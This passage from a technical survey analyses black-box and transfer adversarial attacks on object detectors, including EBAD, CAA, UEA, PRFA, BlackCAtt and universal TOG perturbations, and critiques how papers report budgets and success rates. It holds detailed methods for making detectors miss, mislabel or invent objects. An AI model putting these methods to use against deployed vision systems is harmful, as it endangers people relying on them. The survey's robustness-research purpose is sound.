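*TrackFlood* also tests a cap on the number of detections that reach the tracker. With YOLO26 and a budget of 8/255, a cap of five reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.03 times the clean time, but on clean video it let through only 67% of detections. With RT-DETR, which reports more objects, a cap of ten let through 42%. The cap also does not fully limit the tracker's work. The tracker keeps objects for 30 frames after they were last detected, so ten false detections per frame could still build up to about 300 tracked objects.

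## Attacks without access to the detector's gradients

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can run the search on a surrogate model, or submit changed images to the target and keep the changes that help. The distance limit stays the same, because measuring δ requires no access to the detector.

### Several surrogates at once

A perturbation made on one detector often fails on another. For example, Chow and colleagues found that TOG perturbations made on Faster R-CNN transferred very poorly to SSD. Attackers therefore often use several surrogates, reasoning that a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unseen detector.

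Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, introduced an attack of this kind called EBAD. It minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

Σ αᵢ Lᵢ(x + δ) subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Lᵢ is the training loss of surrogate i, computed with labels that describe the output the attacker wants, and αᵢ is its weight. The search is ordinary PGD, so the projection keeps the perturbation within the distance limit at every step.

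The weights matter because detectors' losses have very different scales. In a mislabelling attack, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, the search would mostly attack YOLOv3. EBAD sets each surrogate's weight to the average of the losses divided by that surrogate's own loss. If the two losses are 60 and 1, the average is 30.5 and the weights are 0.51 and 30.5, so both weighted losses start at 30.5. This removes the difference in scale between the losses, but the gradients may still differ in size.

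EBAD then uses the target's responses to adjust the weights:

1. The attacker runs PGD on the surrogates with the balanced weights and submits the result to the target.
2. If the attack fails, the attacker raises or lowers one weight, runs PGD again and submits the new image.
3. The attacker keeps the value that gives the lowest loss on the target, then moves on to the next weight.

The attack needs only a few queries because it searches over a handful of weights instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The attacker needs full access to the surrogate models and enough of the target's output to compute a loss.

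The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the attack made the detector label a chosen object as a chosen class that was not in the image. The attack used 500 VOC images, an L∞ budget of 10 grey levels and at most five queries. None of the three target detectors was a surrogate.

| Surrogates and weights | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN alone | 31.3 | 31.2 | 10.6 |
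| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, equal weights | 11.6 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| The same two, balanced | 30.9 | 33.4 | 12.2 |
| The same two, balanced and then adjusted | 53.2 | 56.6 | 29.0 |
| Five surrogates, balanced and then adjusted | 68.9 | 70.2 | 53.2 |

Adding YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN with equal weights made the attack much worse, and balancing the weights only brought it back to about the level of Faster R-CNN alone. With two surrogates, nearly all the gain came from the queries. Some of that gain may come from trying several times, since the attack succeeds if any submitted image works. A comparison with random changes to the weights would show how much.

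The choice of surrogates also matters, but a surrogate does not always help most against detectors with a similar architecture. With a budget of 20 grey levels, replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR raised the success rate on DETR, which is also a transformer, from 48.0% to 56.0%. The rate on RetinaNet, which is not a transformer, also rose by 8 percentage points.

### Changing the objects around the target object

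*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier attack, from an overlapping group, that also changes the labels of other objects in the image. Detectors use information from the whole scene, and a sofa is more plausible next to a potted plant than next to a cow. The context-aware attack (CAA) therefore adds "helper" objects that usually appear with the false class.

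The attacker first counts how often classes appear together in a public dataset. In one example, chairs account for 46% of the objects that appear alongside tables. To make the detector label a bird as a table, the attacker might also make it label a second bird as a chair and detect a nonexistent chair nearby, with a typical size and distance from the table. The attacker uses these labels and boxes as the target output for a TOG-style mislabelling loss, summed over Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

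CAA first computes a perturbation with no helpers and submits the perturbed image to the target. After each failure it adds one helper and computes a new perturbation, for up to six queries in total. The attacker needs only the target's boxes and labels, because CAA uses the response only to decide whether to stop. The experiments limit the perturbation's L∞ norm to 10, 20 or 30 grey levels. In the paper's update rule, ε is the step size, not this limit.

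Cai and colleagues also tested helpers with random labels and positions. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six detectors that were not surrogates.

| Dataset and budget | No helpers | Random helpers | Helpers that fit the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 grey levels | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| VOC, 20 grey levels | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| COCO, 10 grey levels | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |

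Random helpers provide between half and four-fifths of the improvement, so most of the benefit on VOC does not depend on a plausible scene. Changing more of the image's labels may itself help, and each new set of helpers also gives the attacker another attempt. Context adds to the improvement, but less than the comparison with no helpers suggests.

Under the same conditions, EBAD succeeds more often than CAA, at 53.2% against 22.6% on RetinaNet at 10 grey levels. Context may matter more when the target checks for it. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) considers a system that rejects images containing unlikely combinations of objects. An attack on this system succeeds only if the object gets the false label and the whole list of detections looks consistent. The attacker plans the combination in advance and sends no queries.

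### Losses on internal features

A surrogate's final layers are often specific to its design. DAG's loss, for example, needs region proposals, which SSD does not have. Detectors with and without region proposals still begin with a backbone that turns the image into feature maps, and different detectors may use the same type of backbone. An attacker can define the loss on those feature maps instead.

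Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, did this in an attack called UEA. Its feature loss, which the attacker minimises, is

Σ ‖A ⊙ (X − R)‖₂, where the sum runs over two layers of the backbone

X is the feature map of the attacked image, and R is a fixed map of random values. The loss pulls the features towards R, which contains no useful information about the image. The weights A concentrate the loss on likely objects. To calculate a pixel's weight, UEA adds the scores of the region proposals that cover it and divides by the total number of proposals, 300. A pixel covered by 60 proposals with an average score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.18, compared with 0.003 for a background pixel covered by three proposals with an average score of 0.3.

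UEA trains a second network, the generator, to turn a clean image into an attacked one, so it doesn't need a new search for each image. Training minimises the feature loss, DAG's class loss and the L2 distance from the clean image. A fourth loss term falls when a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, mistakes the generator's output for a clean image. After training on 5,011 VOC images, the generator takes 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 for DAG.

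The attacker needs a surrogate's weights and a set of training images, but no access to the target. The distance limit is much looser than in PGD, because training only penalizes the L2 distance and nothing caps the perturbation on any given new image.

Wei and colleagues trained UEA against Faster R-CNN and also tested it on SSD300. The table gives mAP in percent on the VOC 2007 test set.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
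|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 |
| DAG | 5 | 64 |
| UEA | 5 | 20 |

Without the feature loss, the generator still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had much less effect on SSD300. The feature loss therefore improved transfer in this test. But both detectors use the VGG16 backbone, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a detector with a different backbone.

Sharing a backbone type is not always enough for a perturbation to transfer, either. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested another feature attack, Dispersion Reduction, which makes a feature map more uniform. Perturbations made on a Faster R-CNN model with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered that model's mAP to 5%, but lowered the mAP of FCOS, which also used ResNet-50, only from 54% to 51%. Backbones with the same architecture can have different weights, and Dispersion Reduction also uses a different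 loss from UEA.

A later attack, object-aware significant feature distortion (OSFD), suppresses the features that matter most for detecting objects. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) cites it as earlier work on transferable attacks. As an illustration (not OSFD's own formula), suppose the attacker minimises the sum of the squared features inside detected objects. A strong feature of 3 adds 9 to the loss and a weak one of 0.2 adds 0.04, so the search mostly reduces the strong one. If the attack instead pulled every feature towards a random value, the strong feature's target might be 2.9, and the search would leave it almost unchanged.

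An attacker can minimise a loss like this with PGD, which enforces the usual distance limit by projection. The attacker needs only the surrogate's backbone to compute the features and their gradients, but also needs some way to locate the objects.

### PRFA: changing rectangles and keeping what works

An attacker without a useful surrogate has to learn from the target itself. The parallel rectangle flip attack (PRFA) uses the boxes left after NMS and their confidence scores. Its loss compares each detection with the true objects of the same class:

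- If the detection's score is at least 0.90, it adds the IoU of the two boxes.
- If the score is below 0.90, it adds λ times the difference between the score for that class and the highest score for any other class.

The attacker minimises the total loss. Liang and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the top class's score, but the second part of the loss also depends on the next-best class's score. A detector that returns one score per box does not return that score.

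The loss also jumps at 0.90. Suppose λ is 1, the IoU is 0.80 and the next-best class scores 0.05. If a change to the image lowers the detection's score from 0.91 to 0.89, the loss rises from 0.80 to 0.84, so the search rejects a useful change.

Each step of the search works as follows:

1. The attacker picks random squares in areas where the detector found objects.
2. The attacker fills each square with a perturbation and reverses its sign in half of the square, which makes two rectangles.
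3. The attacker submits the image and keeps the change if the loss falls.

The squares shrink during the search, from about 124 pixels wide at the start to about 22 pixels after 2,000 queries on a 640 × 480 image. The attacker first changes four squares at a time, then two, then one. A large square covers a box and its surroundings, which is meant to stop a neighbouring candidate from replacing that box.

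The distance limit is 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The attacker draws each rectangle's values from the allowed range rather than taking gradient steps, so the perturbation stays within the limit. The attacker also keeps the pixels valid.

The table shows mAP in percent, averaged over IoU thresholds, on 100 COCO images with a limit of about 4,000 queries. NES estimates the gradient from how the loss changes under random noise. Square Attack is a random-search attack on classifiers that Liang and colleagues adapted by giving it PRFA's loss.

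| Attack | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 54 | 45 | 54 |
| NES | 49 | 52 | 41 | 53 |
| Square Attack | 28 | 23 | 25 | 21 |
| PRFA | 21 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Average queries for PRFA | 3,331 | 3,500 | 2,949 | 3,395 |

Estimating the gradient barely worked, while both searches that change whole blocks of pixels did much better. PRFA improved only modestly on Square Attack except against Faster R-CNN, and against FCOS, Square Attack lowered mAP more than PRFA did. The average query counts were close to the limit, so many runs probably used all their queries.

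The perturbations also transferred well. Those made by querying Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 22%, below the 24% that PRFA reached by querying YOLOv3 directly.

Good surrogates can replace most of these queries. Cai and colleagues report that EBAD, using five surrogates, reduced ATSS's mAP to zero with ten queries in a vanishing attack.

### BlackCAtt: finding the pixels that cause a detection

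PRFA looks for vulnerable pixels inside the detected boxes, but Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that this can miss some of them. Their attack, BlackCAtt, first looks for a minimal sufficient pixel set, which is a set of pixels, as small as possible, that still produces the detection when the rest of the image is masked. The tool ReX finds this set by covering parts of the image and checking whether the detection remains.

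In about 62% of 5,437 images, the set of pixels for a YOLOv11 detection extended outside the bounding box. In a test with one simple change per image, such as blurring, changing only pixels outside the box removed the detection in 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for changes inside it. The successful changes outside the box covered about a third as many pixels as those inside.

The basic versions of BlackCAtt need only the detector's boxes and labels. One adds noise to the highest-ranked pixels in the set, and another spreads noise smoothly around 3 to 15 of the most important points. Once an attack works, BlackCAtt tries weaker noise, and the version that selects ranked pixels also tries fewer pixels. This is closer to a search for the smallest perturbation than PRFA's method is. Navaratnarajah and colleagues then count the successful attacks whose perturbations are below a chosen distance.

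One of these distances is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. At an LPIPS limit of 0.05, the best version removed 32.7% of YOLOv11's detections, while noise placed around the edge of the box removed 10.0%.

If the target also returns scores, the attacker can run a loss-based search within the same pixel set. The table gives success rates in percent on YOLOv11 for images with one detection, under an L2 limit of 4/255 and a maximum of 3,500 steps.

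| Search | Remove | Change class | Add a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, whole image | 27.7 | 5.4 | 79.2 |
| Square Attack, sufficient set only | 24.0 | 1.3 | 70.4 |
| PRFA | 17.7 | 0.2 | 55.6 |
| PRFA, sufficient set only | 11.2 | 0.3 | 56.4 |
| BlackCAtt with a loss | 22.8 | 1.4 | 68.3 |

Restricting a search to the sufficient set usually made it less successful, but the attack also changed much less of the image. For Square Attack, the share of changed values fell from 98.7% to 7.2%.

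The attacker did better under an L0 limit. Sparse-RS, a random search that changes a few pixels by any amount, removed 76.9% of detections while changing 0.5% of the image. BlackCAtt's version removed 58.2% with fewer queries and a less noticeable change.

### What L2 ≤ 4/255 means here

Navaratnarajah and colleagues divide their distances by the height, width and number of channels of the image, but do not give the exact formula for L2. Their scale differs from that of an ordinary L2 norm, where 4/255 would allow the attacker to change one pixel value by four grey levels and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

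The Sparse-RS results fit an L2 distance defined as the root-mean-square change. The attack changes 0.5% of the image, and its reported L2 distance averages 0.041. Under this definition, the affected values change by about 0.041/√0.005 = 0.58, which is plausible. The mean squared change could not exceed 0.005, even if every changed value moved across its whole range, and the ordinary norm divided by the number of values would be far smaller still.

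The limit therefore almost certainly means a root-mean-square change of four grey levels. On a 640 × 640 colour image, this is an ordinary L2 norm of about 17.4. This is a moderate budget, so the low success rates don't result from a tiny limit. It is still much tighter than the 13 grey levels in PRFA's original experiments, which may partly explain why PRFA did worse here.

BlackCAtt with a loss used an average of 261 queries to remove a detection, compared with 274 for Square Attack on the whole image. These averages appear to include only successful runs, because most runs failed and each failure could take up to 3,500 steps. BlackCAtt's average also leaves out the roughly 2,125 calls needed to find the pixel set. An attacker can reuse the set for other goals on the same image, but a single removal takes about 2,400 queries in total.

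Images with several objects were much harder to attack. BlackCAtt removed a detection in 4.4% of these cases, the same rate as Square Attack. RT-DETR was also harder to attack than YOLOv11. On images with one detection, Square Attack had a removal rate of 8.1% against RT-DETR.

### One perturbation for every image

An attacker who wants to disrupt live video has no time for thousands of queries per frame. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance, like that of Phantom Sponges, because the same δ is used for every image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization*, trace the idea to attacks on classifiers that built up one perturbation from many images.

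Chow and colleagues made a universal version of TOG for vanishing attacks. The attacker minimises the average loss over a set of training images, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. For each training image x, the update is

δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇ₓ L_adv(x + δ)), −ε, ε )

The attack carries the same δ over from one image to the next. It clips δ to the budget of 0.031 after every update, so the finished perturbation stays within the budget on any image. Training can stop early, once the detector no longer finds a chosen share of the objects.

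A universal perturbation has to compromise between images. Suppose two images have two pixel values each, and the detector gives the object in each image a score of

z_A = 1.4 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ and z_B = 1.4 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂

As in the earlier two-pixel example, an L∞ change of 0.2 is enough for either image alone. But the second pixel must rise for image A and fall for image B, so a single perturbation for both images can use only the first pixel. It then needs a change of 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47, more than twice as much. With a budget of 0.2, the best shared perturbation leaves each score at 0.8.

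The table shows the cost on real detectors, in mAP percent.

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Perturbation for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 12.73 |

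The universal perturbation removed 83% of YOLOv3's clean mAP on VOC and 42% of SSD512's. For the MobileNetV1 model, training took 8 hours, but adding the perturbation to an image then took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for attacking each image separately.

Chow and colleagues trained each universal perturbation with the gradients of the detector it targeted, so their results assume white-box access during training. They call the attack black-box because the attacker needs no access to the detector when applying the perturbation. An attacker who never had the detector's weights would have to train on a surrogate, and the perturbation would then have to transfer to a new detector as well as to new images.

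## What the reported budgets and success rates mean

Attack papers usually report a budget ε and either a success rate or a fall in mAP, but none of these has a fixed meaning. Two attacks with ε = 10 can change an image by very different amounts, and the same detector output can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

### Five uses of ε

Winter and colleagues ran four published attacks on the VOC 2007 test images and measured the perturbations. The table compares each attack's settings with the largest change, in grey levels, to any pixel value in an image, averaged over the images.

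| Attack | ε | What ε limits | Measured L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | The change in the finished image | 10.0 |
| CAA | 10 | The change at each step | 43.5 |
| CAA | 30 | The change at each step | 56.1 |
| OSFD | 5 | The change, but not strictly | 7.0 |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | The L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 90.0 |

EBAD's projection keeps the finished image within ε of the original. In CAA, four steps of 10 in the same direction can move a value by 40. At ε = 10, Winter and colleagues measured a change more than four times the L∞ limit of 10 that Cai and colleagues state.

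*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* defines ε as the root-mean-square change, to compare attacks with random noise of the same strength. For Gaussian noise, ε is the standard deviation. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. If each affected value moves by about half its range, changing 0.1% of the values gives ε = 4, although the L∞ norm is above 100.

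Dividing a norm by the image size can also mislead. Chow and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the number of pixels, which gives TOG 0.120 on SSD300 and 0.070 on SSD512 (in thousandths). The L2 norm of an evenly spread perturbation grows with the image's width, but the number of pixels grows with the square of the width, so the same change per value gives a smaller figure on a larger image. The ratio of the two figures, 1.71, is almost exactly the ratio of the image widths, 512/300, so the typical change per value was about the same on both detectors.

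### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. For one patch of an image, a common form is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + k₁) / (μ² + μ′² + k₁)] · [(2c + k₂) / (σ² + σ′² + k₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the patch before and after the attack, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and c is the covariance between the two versions. The constants k₁ and k₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score is 1 when the two versions are identical.

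The table shows three ways to change every value in a patch by 10 grey levels. All three have the same L∞ norm and, for patches of equal size, the same L2 norm. The mean is 100, and the constants have their usual values of 6.5 and 58.5.

| Patch | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Textured (standard deviation 20) | Every value rises by 10 | 0.995 |
| Textured (standard deviation 20) | Values rise or fall by 10 at random | 0.90 |
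| Smooth (standard deviation 2) | Values rise or fall by 10 at random | 0.40 |

SSIM therefore penalises noise on a clear sky much more than the same noise on grass.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a neural network trained to classify images and measuring the L2 distance between their internal features. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference. Winter and colleagues used AlexNet as the network.

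### Which norm agrees with the perceptual scores?

The next table gives the average measurements by Winter and colleagues, in order of LPIPS. The two norms are in grey levels.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
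| Phantom Sponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

OSFD has the lowest L∞ norm, but its LPIPS on YOLOv3 (0.20 here and 0.19 in the paper's discussion) is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10. Ranking the attacks by L2 norm gives almost the same order as ranking them by LPIPS, with only Phantom Sponges and CAA at ε = 30 changing places. Winter and colleagues conclude that L2 may be a better limit than L∞ for attacks meant to be hard to see.

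The comparison is less fair to OSFD than it looks because OSFD resizes each image during the attack. Winter and colleagues measured the L∞ norm on the resized image, but measured L2, SSIM and LPIPS after resizing it back. VOC images are at most 500 pixels on each side, so changing every colour value by 7 grey levels gives an L2 norm of at most about 6,060. OSFD's averages of 7,708 and 8,256 are higher, so resizing must have added some of the change. Resizing clean images in the same way would show how much of OSFD's LPIPS score comes from the attack.

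The study also did not test human viewers. The researchers looked at sample images and judged that perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hard to see and that those above 0.3 left visible marks. They call this observation purely empirical and say that finding a real threshold would take a separate study. L2 and LPIPS are both calculated, so their agreement supports L2 as a measure of visibility only to the extent that LPIPS predicts what people see in these images.

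Individual images can also differ widely from the average. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean LPIPS was 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so many images scored well below 0.2 or above 0.4. Winter and colleagues recommend judging visibility image by image.

### A comparison with equal budgets

Nguyen and colleagues limited every norm-bounded attack in their comparison to an L∞ norm of 10/255 and ten queries. They used the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017 and took the detectors' weights from the MMDetection software library. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the time per image for the ten-query attack on Faster R-CNN.

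| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 query | Faster R-CNN, 10 queries | YOLOv3, 1 query | YOLOv3, 10 queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 | – |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 | 3.9 s |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 | 6.9 s |
| CAA, two surrogates | 54.4 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 | 28.6 s |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 44.0 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 20.0 s |
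| EBAD, two surrogates | 44.4 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 32.3 s |

Untargeted TOG did best with ten queries, but the work involved in a "query" differs between attacks. A TOG query is one gradient step on the target, while an EBAD query is one image submitted to the target after a whole PGD run on the surrogates. This helps explain why EBAD took much longer.

The scores also favour attacks that aim to lower mAP. EBAD and CAA try to give an object a chosen wrong class, and may succeed while the detector still finds everything else. This may be why EBAD's extra queries did not lower mAP further. Nguyen and colleagues offer a related explanation, having observed that the typical change fell from the limit of 10 to about 5 grey levels as the search continued. But the average PSNR was slightly lower after ten queries than after one (31.8 against 32.1 dB for one surrogate on Faster R-CNN), which means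 slightly more distortion.

TOG's results in Nguyen and colleagues' tests are surprisingly weak. Chow and colleagues tested untargeted TOG with a smaller budget, and it reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC to almost zero and YOLOv3's on COCO from 54.16 to 3.52. Nguyen and colleagues used the paper's description to rewrite TOG for different software, and they warn that their results may differ from the originals. Their figures are better evidence of how well this version of TOG works than of how well the detectors withstand a change of 10/255.

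The same caution applies to their test of EBAD on 49 pairs of surrogate and target. When EBAD used DETR's own gradients, DETR's mAP fell by only 8% of its clean value. Nazeri and colleagues reduced DETR's mAP by more than three-quarters using ordinary PGD with the same L∞ limit. EBAD's result is therefore weak evidence of how robust DETR is to an attacker who has its weights.

A detector's vulnerability to perturbations computed from its own gradients also did not predict its vulnerability to transferred ones. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost 43% of its mAP when EBAD used it as the surrogate, but an average of 4% with other surrogates. A shared backbone type does not guarantee transfer either. Perturbations from other detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone removed 10% to 19% of RetinaNet's mAP, but less than 10% of FCOS's and DETR's, which also have ResNet-50 backbones.

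### How much of the fall is ordinary noise?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested EBAD's perturbations on detectors that were not used to generate them. As a control, they tested random noise with the same L∞ limit. The table gives the fall in mAP as a percentage of the clean score.

| Detector | Random noise | EBAD, two surrogates | EBAD, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 23.1 |
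| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

On the three newer detectors at the bottom, noise did about half as much damage as EBAD with two surrogates. Without the noise control, a reader might attribute the entire fall to the attack.

The two-surrogate attack reduced mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds) most for small objects. On Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, it removed 27% of mAP for objects covering less than 32 × 32 pixels and 14% for objects larger than 96 × 96. On Grounding DINO with Swin-B, it removed 12% and 1.5%. An attack can therefore look stronger just because the dataset contains more small objects.

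### Two scores that separate kinds of error

Winter and colleagues tested seven detectors, with weights trained on COCO, on the VOC 2007 test images. They ran each attack at its authors' settings rather than giving all the attacks the same budget, added other values of ε for EBAD and CAA, and measured the distortion afterwards.

They also added two scores to mAP, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box with the wrong class still counts as correct if it is in the right place. The classification success ratio (CSR) takes the most confident box that overlaps each true object sufficiently and checks its class:

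CSR = objects found with the correct class / all true objects

Suppose an image contains a person and a dog, and the detector finds them with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. The table shows the effect of three attacks, with mAP averaged over these two classes.

| Effect of the attack | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The dog becomes a horse | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| The dog disappears | 50 | 50 | 50 |
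| Two false dogs appear, with confidence 0.99 | 67 | 50 | 100 |

CSR and AP_loc together distinguish attacks that mislabel objects from attacks that make them disappear, which mAP alone cannot do. CSR also falls when an object disappears, so it is not entirely independent of localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it that way. A fall in CSR therefore indicates mislabelling only when AP_loc falls much less.

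EBAD's effect on YOLOv3 fits this pattern. At ε = 30, AP_loc fell by 19.5% of its clean value and CSR by 51.0%, so the detector still found most objects but often gave them the wrong class. OSFD, by contrast, reduced AP_loc from 79.6 to 5.2 but left CSR at 25.6. The detector still found and correctly classified about a quarter of the objects, and the very low AP_loc suggests that many confident false boxes surrounded them.

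### Transfer to seven detectors

The next table gives the fall in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as a percentage of each detector's clean score. CAA and EBAD use both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and EBAD also queries YOLOv3. The names after OSFD show which detector the researchers used to make the perturbations.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
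|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX-l | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
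| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transferred far better than CAA and EBAD, and had lower LPIPS scores than either at these settings. DINO was the detector most resistant to transferred attacks. Its largest drop in mAP, 40.2%, still left it with an mAP of about 54.

Winter and colleagues interpret DINO's results as a gap between convolutional networks and transformers. The table only partly supports this, because DETR is also a transformer detector and lost up to 93.4% of its mAP. The perturbations that worked best on DINO came from Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone, which belongs to the same family as DINO's Swin-L backbone. Perturbations made on a model more similar to DINO might transfer better. None of these tests used DINO's own gradients, so they do not show how well DINO would resist a white-box attack.

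The two comparisons report very different results even where their settings look similar. With two surrogates and ε = 10, CAA removed 17% of Faster R-CNN's mAP in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and 89% in Winter and colleagues' tests. The different uses of ε may explain part of this gap, since Nguyen and colleagues list CAA as respecting the L∞ limit of 10. EBAD removed 23% in one study and 64% in the other, and the uses of ε cannot explain that gap because ε is a strict limit for EBAD in both. The datasets, detector weights and attack settings all differed, and neither study isolates their effects.

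### A different implementation or image size

Perturbations can depend on details that rarely appear in a paper's summary. Winter and colleagues tested TOG's perturbations on the YOLOv3 model that came with TOG and on MMDetection's YOLOv3. The table gives mAP on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| TOG attack | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Untargeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
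| Vanishing | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Fabrication | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.4 | 69.7 |

Two models called "YOLOv3" can differ in their weights, input processing and training data, so an attacker who knows only the name of the target's architecture may have much less useful information than it seems.

Resizing can also remove most of a perturbation's effect. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it. When Winter and colleagues tested the images at the attacked size, AFOG with an L∞ norm of 30 grey levels reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23. After they resized the images back to their original dimensions, DETR's mAP was 66.56, compared with 80.3 on clean images.

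For example, suppose the attacker changes a row of four pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and a program then halves the image's width by averaging neighbouring pairs. The changes in each pair average to 0, so the perturbation vanishes. Changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 have the same Lp norms but survive as +8 and −8.

Chow and colleagues measured this effect in 2020. They made perturbations for Faster R-CNN at 600 × 600 pixels and then resized the attacked images. The table gives mAP in percent. Without the attack, mAP was about 68 at all of these sizes.

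| Attack | 400 × 400 | 500 × 500 | 700 × 700 | 800 × 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 29.5 | 15.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| R-AP | 54.3 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| DAG | 59.8 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 13.8 |

TOG, R-AP and DAG all reduced mAP to below 5 at the original image size. R-AP and DAG distorted the image much less than TOG, as measured by SSIM, but lost more of their effect after resizing. A perturbation with a low distortion score can therefore be less robust to resizing.

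AFOG's two scores are both valid, but for different attackers. The lower one applies to an attacker who can feed the resized image straight into the network, and the higher one to an attacker who submits an image at its original size. The score of 66.56 reflects how fragile these particular perturbations are to resizing. Resizing by interpolation has a usable gradient, so an attacker who expects it could include it in the search and produce perturbations that do more damage.

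### What happens as the budget grows

Testing an attack at a single budget doesn't show how its effect changes with the budget. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* tests seven budgets from 0.25 to 16 grey levels on a Faster R-CNN model that represents each class as a string of bits. The model's AP on clean VOC images, averaged over IoU thresholds, was 40.4, close to the 41.0 of an ordinary version. The researchers ran all four kinds of TOG attack for ten steps. They set the step size to a quarter of the budget (ε/4), so that the search could always reach the limit in four steps.

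| ε | Four TOG attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 2 | AP falls substantially | AP does not fall |
| 4 to 16 | AP is close to zero | AP falls, most with salt-and-pepper noise |

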